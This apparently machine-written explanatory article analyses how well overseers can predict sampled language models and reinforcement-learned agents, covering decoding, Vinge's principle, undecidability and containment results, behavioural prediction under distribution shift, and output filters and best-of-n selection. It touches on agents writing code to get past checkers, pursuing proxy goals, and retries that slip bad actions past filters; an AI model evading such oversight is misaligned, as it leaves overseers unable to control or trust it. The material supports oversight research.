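# Can Overseers Predict the Actions of Language Models and Reinforcement-Learned Agents?

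## How sampled models and learned policies choose an action

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers use such models to build chatbots and agents. In these agents, the model's output can run a program, query a database or send an email, and the result comes back to the model as new text. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. The developer scores the results of an agent's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Many current systems are language models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning.

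Neither method produces a written list of what the system will do. People still have to approve its steps, release it to the public, set its permissions and give it work. These people, and the monitoring software that does part of the same job, are the system's overseers. What they can know in advance depends on how the system chooses an action and which parts of that process are random.

### From scores to a random draw

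A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and its output grows one token at a time. At each step the network takes the text so far, called the context, and computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are scores (engineers call them logits). They can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

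pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The exponential makes every result positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

Suppose an agent has three possible actions: reading a file (score 2), searching the web (score 1) and deleting a file (score 0). At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles the gaps between them, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

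The decoder, the software that picks the token, can use these probabilities in different ways. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method as deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, although deployed agents can vary from run to run even at temperature zero. Sampling gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, then draws a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose share contains it. In the example at temperature 1, reading covers 0 to 0.67, searching 0.67 to 0.91, and deletion 0.91 to 1, so a draw of 0.95 leads the agent to delete the file.

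Temperature affects unlikely actions most. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. If the action scores stay the same, the probability of denial is about 0.1% at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2.

Plain sampling can choose any token, because the exponential function never returns zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) links incoherent text to the long tail of unlikely tokens. A common remedy is top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced. The decoder keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones. *The Probabilistic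 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the range for p. Depending on the context, the group can contain anywhere from one token to about a thousand.

With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, reading and searching together reach 0.91, so deletion is excluded and the other two rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. With p at 0.95, deletion is possible again, with its full 9% probability. It also returns if p stays at 0.9 and the temperature rises to 2, provided that the decoder applies the temperature before it selects the group, as in the construction that *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) analyses. Such an exclusion therefore holds only for one context and one combination of settings. Similarly, *BEAVER* (2025), a verification method, bounds the probability of a model's outputs under the distribution that the decoding settings produce, and those settings have to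 stay consistent throughout.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) made a theoretical case for truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution that the model approximates. This guarantee concerns plausible language, which includes text in which somebody deletes the wrong file.

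### From text to action

An action usually takes many tokens to write. An agent's software waits for the model to finish its output, parses it, and carries out any action it finds there. This is typically a tool call, a line of structured text that names a program and the inputs to run it with. *ReAct* (2022) proposed interleaving written reasoning with such actions, and many later agents follow this pattern. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes one of them, with a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, the software appends the tool's result to the context, and the model writes again. The cycle ends when the model writes that the task is complete or impossible.

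Small differences between tokens can therefore have large effects on what an agent does later. In ordinary chat, a different token usually just changes the wording. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent's database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries are nearly identical as text, but they return different records, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on those records.

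The loop also makes the probability of an action hard to calculate, even for someone with full access to the model's scores. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The probability of an action is the sum of these products over every output that parses to that action, including every stretch of reasoning that might precede the tool call. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only 20 tokens, which is too many to add up. In practice, an overseer has to estimate the probability by running the agent many times and counting how often it takes the action.

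### Reward, policy and exploration

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions according to its policy, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that gives the probability of each available action in each state. A sampled language model fits this definition, with the context as the state. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward, and training aims to maximize the expected total reward over time. This total is usually R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

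In reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward and deliberately leaves the behaviour open. A designer who could list the right action for every situation would not need reinforcement learning, and it is often far easier to recognise a good result than to spell out the steps that lead to it. Rewarding intermediate steps causes other problems. For example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. But a designer who specifies only the result has to watch the agent to find out how it behaves.

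The agent has to try actions that do not look best at the time so that the algorithm can find out which ones earn reward. This is exploration, and it competes with exploitation, which means using actions that have already earned high rewards. A simple training rule shows how exploration can change a policy. After each try, the algorithm raises the chosen action's score by the reward times one minus that action's probability, and lowers every other action's score by the reward times that action's own probability. Suppose the three actions from before start with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the designer sets a reward of 1 for freeing disk space, without mentioning file deletion. The agent happens to draw deletion, which had a 9% chance, and frees space. The scores change to about 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, which raises the probability of deletion to 30%. Real training takes many more steps, each far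 smaller, but the direction is the same.

### Chance in training, chance at run time

Randomness affects an agent both during training and in use, and the two are easy to confuse. During training, the network's starting values, the order of the examples and the agent's exploratory actions all involve randomness. So does dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network while it learns. A second training run with different random numbers may therefore produce a different policy.

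Once training stops, the network's weights are fixed and dropout is off. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the computation from context to scores is then deterministic under controlled conditions. Outputs can still vary because of the decoder's random draw and changes outside the model, such as to a web page or a database. The draw is repeatable in principle, because a pseudo-random generator that starts from the same number (the seed) produces the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script in which two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample from the same seed and should write the same text. A seed helps an overseer reconstruct an incident afterwards, but it helps with prediction only if the overseer can first run an identical copy somewhere harmless and the tools and web pages give that copy the same replies.

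A system can be hard to predict even without randomness. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that "frozen" systems, which no longer learn while in operation, can also be unpredictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor from a given family can achieve within a given budget. For a deterministic system, that error is zero if the family contains every computable function, but finding the perfect predictor may be intractable under any realistic budget. Predictability in this sense depends on both the system and whoever is trying to predict it, so a better-equipped overseer may succeed where another fails.

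Chance limits how accurate a forecast can be, whatever the forecaster's budget. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this probability exactly still has an expected Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome) of 0.21, where zero would be perfect.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) separates the same two obstacles, calling them epistemic (not having seen enough of a system) and aleatory (the system's own randomness). Someone can understand a die completely and still fail to predict the next roll. In the paper's experiment, participants saw 20 outputs of a simple program that labels sentences as positive or negative, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. When the researchers added random noise to the program, predictions became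 worse, but participants did not feel that the program was any less predictable. Each noisy version was tested with only 25 crowdworkers, and the program was much simpler than a language model, so the result may not carry over to professional overseers. It is still a reason not to treat an overseer's confidence as a measure of accuracy.

### Entropy, and a path of twenty steps

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is

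H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero bits when one action is certain and 1.58 bits when three actions are equally likely. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the three terms (−p log₂ p) are 0.39, 0.50 and 0.31, which add up to 1.20 bits. At temperature 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.64 bits. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* shows that the softmax formula gives exactly the distribution that maximises expected score plus T times entropy, where T is the temperature and entropy is measured in natural units (nats). A higher temperature therefore gives entropy more weight relative to expected score.

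Uncertainty accumulates over an agent's many steps. The table below assumes that the agent takes 20 steps and that each offers the same three actions with the same scores.

| Temperature | Probabilities (read, search, delete) | Entropy per step | Runs that follow the likeliest path | Runs with at least one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.64 bits | about 6% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 bits | about 0.03% | 85% |
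| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.47 bits | about 0.0001% | 98% |

At temperature 1, the best possible guess about the full 20-step path is right in roughly 3 out of 10,000 runs. Each step has 1.20 bits of uncertainty, so the path has 24 bits, the same as choosing at random from 17 million equally likely paths. Halving the temperature reduces the uncertainty to the equivalent of about 6,800 equally likely paths.

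In a real run, earlier steps affect later ones, so what the agent reads at step 3 changes the scores at step 4. Steps also differ in how predictable they are. Many are close to forced, because once a tool call has begun, most of what follows is syntax, but a handful have several plausible options. If 18 of the 20 steps each had an option with 99% probability and the other two matched the example at temperature 1, the most likely path would occur in about 37% of runs. The table is meant to show how quickly moderate uncertainty compounds, not to estimate how predictable any actual agent is.

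### Four things an overseer might predict

Whether an agent's actions are predictable depends on what the overseer is trying to predict. For the agent in the middle row of the table, a forecast that most runs will include a deletion is almost always right, even though a forecast of the exact path is almost always wrong. It therefore helps to distinguish four kinds of prediction.

| Kind of prediction | What the overseer states | Everyday example | Oversight task that needs it |
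|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prediction | The action that comes next | A barista knows that a regular will order a flat white | Approving a single step |
| Rate prediction | How often a kind of action occurs over many runs | An insurer expects 40 claims from 1,000 drivers, without knowing whose | Deciding on a release |
| Exclusion | Actions that will not occur | A debit card with a £300 daily limit will not pay out £500 | Setting permissions |
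| Outcome prediction | How the task ends, whatever the steps | A passenger expects the taxi to reach the station by noon, by whichever route | Delegating a task |

To approve a step, an overseer has to predict it exactly only if they can't see it first. Many agents can display a command and wait for consent, which lets the overseer judge the command instead of guessing it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls deciding before seeing the output anticipative and deciding afterward reactive, and notes that the reactive case is easier. Automatic filters have the same advantage, since they check candidate actions that have already been generated. The overseer still has to predict the command's effect, which depends on files and systems that the display may not show.

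Being unable to predict exact actions matters less for a release decision, because the decision covers a great many runs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about control in general, defines unpredictability as the inability to predict an intelligent system's specific actions, but accepts that statistical analysis can still do better than chance. Overseers have to consider the rate of harmful actions together with the scale of use, since a harmful action that occurs once in a million runs will occur about a hundred times in a hundred million.

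A low rate of unwanted actions is also no basis for granting permissions, because softmax alone never rules an action out. Someone who gives an agent access to a payroll system wants to know that certain things will not happen. Decoding rules can guarantee some of this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes grammar-constrained decoding, which limits the vocabulary at each step to tokens that keep the output valid under a formal grammar. This makes malformed tool calls impossible, but a well-formed call can still name the wrong employee. Controls outside the model can exclude actions more firmly. A correctly configured account without deletion rights cannot delete anything, whatever tokens the decoder draws. Hydari and Iqbal likewise advise checking actions and their arguments before execution, and not only the text.

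People decide whether to delegate a task based on the outcome they expect. An overseer can often predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the intermediate steps, as *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) acknowledges, but an average success rate may be too coarse to guide that decision. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger can look at the route and decide whether to get in. Another's failures follow no simple pattern, so its passengers have only the average to go on. An overseer can also predict the outcome correctly but miss a step that nobody would have approved. The agent that must free disk space may succeed every time but sometimes do so by deleting the backups.

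## Arguments and proofs about the limits of prediction

The best-known argument about the limits of prediction is Vinge's principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, states it as the claim that an agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent agent in a domain too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

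### Copying a better player

The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a weaker player can name, in any position, the move that Deep Blue will make.
2. The player can then sit down at a board and make that move every time.
3. Someone who always makes Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. But the player is weaker than Deep Blue, so the supposition must be false.

It follows only that the player cannot predict every move. Many moves are easy to predict, such as recapturing a queen, and a player could predict nine moves out of ten and still lose because of the tenth.

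The argument also applies only in domains that people have not solved. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives tic-tac-toe as an exception. People who know the basic strategies already play it perfectly, so a program cannot surprise them with better moves. There must also be a real gap in skill on the task. An agent that renames files according to a fixed pattern does nothing that its user could not do, so Vinge's principle gives no reason to expect surprises from it. Yudkowsky notes, however, that a less capable system can still surprise people if it searches among options that they find hard to handle.

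Finally, the principle applies only to unaided prediction. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue on a laptop can predict all its moves by running the copy. This doesn't contradict the principle, because with the laptop that person can also play as well as Deep Blue. Arbital includes the qualifier "without machine aid", and a reader points out in a comment under the article that a person could in theory work through the program's calculations on paper, though this would take unfeasibly long. Overseers at an AI developer can also run a copy of the model, because they hold its weights, but they are limited by the practical difficulty of reproducing a run exactly.

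Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies the copying argument to superintelligence in *Unpredictability of AI*. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. But a person who predicts by running a copy does not become a superintelligence, so the proof shows at most that nobody can predict all of the system's decisions by their own judgement. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the paper with a suitably narrow subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

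Yampolskiy draws the broader conclusion that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. This does not follow from the proof, because an overseer may be able to rule out every harmful action without knowing which harmless one the system will choose. His literature review quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities even for a dominant AI.

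### Surer of the outcome, less sure of the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people become less sure of a chess program's next move, but more sure that it will win, as the program gets better.

The article illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess program that draws each move at random from the probabilities that a human opponent assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The opponent's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move that the opponent thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the opponent has probably overlooked something good about it, as many observers did when the Go program AlphaGo played move 37.

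Skill and chance are therefore separate sources of unpredictability, and a language model whose outputs are sampled can have both. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's next action harder to predict without making the model more capable. When an agent does something unexpected, an overseer cannot tell from the surprise alone whether the agent found a better route or the decoder drew an unlikely token.

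To predict the outcome, an overseer also needs evidence that the system is competent and evidence of what it is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers had both. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew how the program searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it was trying to win. The overseers of a language model or a reinforcement-learned agent have to infer its goals from its training and behaviour, so they should be less confident about outcomes, especially in situations unlike those in training.

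### No general test for harmful programs

A second family of arguments comes from the theory of computation and does not depend on intelligence. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call it undecidable because no such algorithm exists. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not.

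*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which can be illustrated with the property of doubling a number. For any program that may or may not halt, we can write a new program that first runs the old one and then doubles whatever number the user entered. The new program doubles numbers if the old one halts, and otherwise never returns anything. A test that could always recognise doubling programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

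Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same construction to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their program runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and then carries out an action that harms humans. It causes harm exactly when the computation halts, so a perfect test for harm would again solve the halting problem. To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that the state of the world can supply any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it, meaning let it act whenever it will do no harm and stop it otherwise.

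The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake, so a checker that handles only some programs, sometimes gives no verdict or occasionally errs may still be possible. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they describe approximate solutions with a small but positive error rate as the best case.

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not apply to every trait people might want in a machine, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture, together with a guarantee that the system halts,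 instead of checking for alignment afterwards.

### One program, with a time limit

Rice's theorem is about programs in general, but an overseer usually wants to know about one particular system. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines, but accepts that a system can be too complex to predict in practice even if prediction is possible in principle.

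A single program can defeat every available test. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not been able to prove or disprove. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong. Such programs seem to be rare unless someone constructs them on purpose, and after simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as adversarial rather than typical. It is therefore most relevant to an overseer who suspects that an agent is writing code to get past a checker.

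These results can apply to language models too. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a fixed model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, can in principle carry out any computation if it always picks the most likely token and can keep writing without limit. A deployed agent has limited memory, time and output length. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that such limits restore decidability, because a checker can go through every possible case.

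Prediction is difficult because there are so many possible cases. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible paths, which a computer can list, but an agent that writes free text has far too many to list. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must, for some programs, take essentially T steps itself, so it saves almost no time over running the program. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder, a relative of the networks in language models, give a particular answer. The problem is undecidable for an idealised network. It becomes decidable with the fixed-width arithmetic of real hardware, but no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can solve every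 case.

An overseer can often rule out an action more easily than predict it, because it can choose which programs to allow. Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program can confirm that it has broken a prohibition, but that no checkable set of rules can certify all the programs that never will. An overseer does not need to certify all of these programs, only to have checkable rules that admit every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. For example, it could admit only programs that contain no delete command and cannot call other programs. These rules would reject some harmless programs, including any with a delete command that never runs, but no admitted program could delete a file.

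Yudkowsky observes that a novice who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still be sure that it will not reach out and upset the board. But he cautions that every computer is part of a much larger world than the game it plays, and gives the extreme example of a program that uses its own transistors as a radio to get onto the internet. How reliably an overseer can rule out actions therefore depends on how well the overseer knows what the system can affect.

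### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Many overseers can neither inspect an agent's code nor run a copy of it. They have records of what the agent did in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much such an overseer can infer.

They work with structural causal models. Such a model lists the variables in a situation and gives each one a function that computes its value from other variables and from unobserved background factors, which follow a probability distribution. To represent an intervention, such as a drug that sets blood pressure to a certain level, one replaces the function for blood pressure with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged.

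One such model describes the real environment. Another, the agent's world model, describes how the agent would have to picture that environment for its choices to make sense. Bellot and colleagues claim only that the agent acts as if it had a world model, not that it literally contains one. They assume that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its world model, where utility ranges from 0 to 1. The observer sees the context, the decisions and the resulting utility, and has enough data to know the probability of every outcome after every decision. In the basic version, the agent is also "grounded", meaning that its world model gives the right probabilities for the effects of its decisions in the observed environment. This is plausible if the agent learned by reinforcement learning in that environment.

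Several world models can fit the same records and still disagree about a new environment. The observer therefore has to consider all of them, which leads to two definitions:

- An agent is *weakly predictable* in a shifted environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the records makes some alternative better.
- An agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

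Weak predictability means ruling out at least one of the agent's options, and strong predictability means predicting its exact choice. If the agent has only two options, ruling out one identifies the other, so the definitions are equivalent.

### Two treatments and a second drug

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects whether a treatment works. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only the overall frequencies, not each patient's type. In the records, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B.

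A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets blood pressure to 1. The table shows two possible world models that match the records exactly and differ only in their predictions for these patients.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in the records | Records: A / B | Model 1, with second drug: A / B | Model 2, with second drug: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
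| 2 | 0 | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | 0 | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | 1 | works / works | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | 0 | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

An AI with model 1 would prescribe B to the new patients, and one with model 2 would prescribe A. The records don't show which model the AI has. The models are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They can differ for the other three types because nobody has observed those patients with a blood pressure of 1.

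Bellot and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a general test for interventions that set a variable to a known value. For each decision, let q be the share of cases in the records where the variable already had its new value. Let p be the share of cases that also match the context in which the agent must choose, and let m be the average utility in those cases. Across all the world models that fit the records, the expected utility of the decision then lies between

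worst case = mp / (p + 1 − q)

best case = (mp + 1 − q) / (p + 1 − q)

The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its best case is worse than some other decision's worst case. The example has no further context, so p equals q and both denominators are 1. Blood pressure was 1 in 40% of cases, and in those cases treatment B always worked and treatment A worked half the time. B's success rate therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, and A's between 0.2 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

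The AI would be predictable under more familiar conditions. If, at a blood pressure of 1, B still always worked and A still worked half the time, the observer could rule out A once more than two thirds of the recorded patients had that blood pressure. At 90%, B's success rate would be at least 0.9 and A's at most 0.55.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) also finds that observing a policy is not enough to identify the world model behind it. Without outside verification, an observer may infer a model that explains the agent's behaviour but is wrong about the environment.

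### Wider and narrower bounds

The other theorems in the paper vary what the observer knows. Records from several environments make the bounds tighter. If the agent learns that some part of the environment will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however long the records are. Data about the new environment can help in that case. For example, the hospital may know that 90% of an older group of patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in the records, without knowing why.

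The table below gives the smallest possible advantage of one treatment over the other, in expected utility under the AI's world model. The observer can rule out the worse treatment only if this number is above zero. A value of −1 means the records provide no information about the choice.

| What the observer knows or assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The basic example with the second drug | −0.4 | −0.8 |
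| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy goal, which is met at least 90% of the time when the treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI pursues a proxy goal with no known link to the treatment's success | −1 | −1 |
| Older patients, with only their blood pressure known | −0.55 | −1 |

The proxy rows matter most for oversight because an agent may have learned a goal that only correlated with reward during training. An observer who knows nothing about how that goal relates to the reward cannot rule out any behavior in the new environment.

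Bellot and colleagues also note that their bounds assume unlimited data and may be unreliable for systems with feedback, such as agents whose actions change what they see next. They leave out anything the agent might say about its plans, because its statements may not match its actions.

For a language model that samples its outputs, the assumption that the agent always chooses the best option is just as important. The paper partly relaxes this assumption by ruling out a decision only if an alternative is better by some minimum margin. But a sampled agent may still occasionally make a decision that the theorem rules out, so the overseer still needs to know how often the agent departs from its best option, or must block the decision by other means.

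## What happens when many candidates are generated and some are kept

Some systems generate dozens or hundreds of candidate actions and use a filter to keep only one. An overseer of such a system has to predict what the model and the filter will do together, which can differ greatly from what the model does alone. An overseer who cannot predict the agent's next action may still be able to stop bad actions by filtering the candidates.

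### Rejecting and retrying

The simplest filter discards any candidate that fails a check and has the model generate another, until one passes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this rewind-and-repeat. The result is the model's original distribution conditioned on passing. Candidates that fail get a probability of zero. For all the others,

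new probability = original probability / w

where w is the pass rate, the share of the model's candidates that pass. On average the model needs 1/w tries.

For the earlier agent, which can read a file, search the web or delete a file, a filter that rejects deletion gives the same result as top-p sampling with p at 0.9. At temperature 1, the entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.84 bits. But a filter can make the next action harder to predict. If an agent reads a file 98% of the time and takes each of two other actions 1% of the time, a filter that rejects reading leaves each of the other two with a 50% chance.

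Real filters make mistakes. Suppose that 5% of candidates are bad, and that the filter passes 1% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. Then 0.05% of all candidates are bad and pass, and 90.25% are good and pass. So about 0.06% of the candidates that pass are bad, roughly a ninetieth of the original rate.

That figure holds only while 5% of candidates are bad. In an unusual situation where 99% are bad, the agent needs about 50 tries to get a candidate past the same filter, and that candidate is bad 51% of the time. If the software instead stopped the agent at the first rejection, a bad action would get through in just under 1% of these cases. To predict the rate of bad actions, an overseer therefore has to know whether the agent may retry, and should treat a long run of rejections as a warning.

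### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling generates n candidates independently and keeps the one a scoring function ranks highest. The scoring function is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

If the scorer ranks some action above all others, best-of-n chooses it whenever it appears at least once among the candidates. For an action with probability p per sample, the chance of this is

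1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the highest-ranked action has a 0.1% chance per sample, it is kept in about 10% of cases at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. The lowest-ranked action is kept only if all n candidates are that action, which has probability pⁿ, where p is its chance per sample. To calculate the probability of keeping any given action, Beirami and colleagues subtract the chance that all n candidates rank strictly below it from the chance that all n rank at or below it.

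The table applies this to the three-action agent. The scorer rewards freed disk space, so it ranks deletion first, searching second and reading last. The last two columns measure how far the new distribution is from the original.

| n | Read | Search | Delete | Entropy | Divergence from original | Upper bound on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.20 bits | 0 | 0 |
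| 4 | 20% | 49% | 31% | 1.49 bits | 0.49 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 0.1% | 22% | 78% | 0.77 bits | 1.65 nats | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.02 bits | 2.39 nats | 3.17 nats |

The agent is harder to predict with four candidates than with one, but with 64 it deletes a file almost every time. If the scorer ranked the actions in the opposite order, the same model with four candidates would read a file in 98.7% of cases and delete one in about 1 case in 15,000.

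Best-of-n therefore makes behaviour easier to predict only for someone who knows how the scorer ranks candidates, including unusual ones. Two scorers might agree on everything except one action that has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample, which the first ranks highest and the second lowest. Testing them on a few dozen ordinary outputs would probably show no difference. At n = 1,000, however, the first scorer would pick that action in 63% of cases and the second almost never.

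An overseer is more likely to find such disagreements by generating a large pool of candidates and reading those the scorer ranks highest than by reading random samples. When outputs rarely repeat, half of what best-of-1,000 selects comes from the top 0.07% of the scorer's ranking, which random samples seldom include.

### How far selection moves the distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far the new distribution is from the original. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its original one, averaged over outputs drawn from the new distribution, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

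Many papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and only 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and can be far from the true value. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. However large n is, selection can at most double the probability of a 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

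The bound is tight when the model is unlikely to generate the same output twice among the n candidates. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap between the bound and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16, with no output more likely than one in a million, the gap is less than 0.0005 nats. The bound becomes loose when the top-ranked output is likely enough to appear several times. In tests with Gemma 9B, a Google model, the bound became loose by about n = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

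An agent's full outputs, including reasoning, hardly ever repeat word for word, so the bound is usually close to the actual divergence for whole texts. Overseers care more about actions, and many different texts lead to the same action, so the divergence between distributions of actions can be much smaller.

The divergence is an average, so even when it is small, the probability of a single action can change a lot. But best-of-n can choose an action only if it is among the n candidates, so it can make an action at most n times as likely. If a harmful action occurs in at most one in a million single samples, best-of-100 will choose it in at most one case in 10,000. An overseer can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the scorer, but it is useful only if the original rate is very low and the overseer has good evidence for that rate.

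### Training as another way to reweight candidates

Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring outputs more common, by changing the model instead of selecting among its outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximises reward, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward function.

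To prevent it, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises J is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for output x and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into J. The objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

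Suppose the three-action agent earns a reward of 1 for deleting a file and 0 otherwise. The optimum raises the probability of deletion from 9% to 21% when β is 1, to 84% when β is 0.25, and to more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. Reading remains 2.7 times as likely as searching because both earn the same reward.

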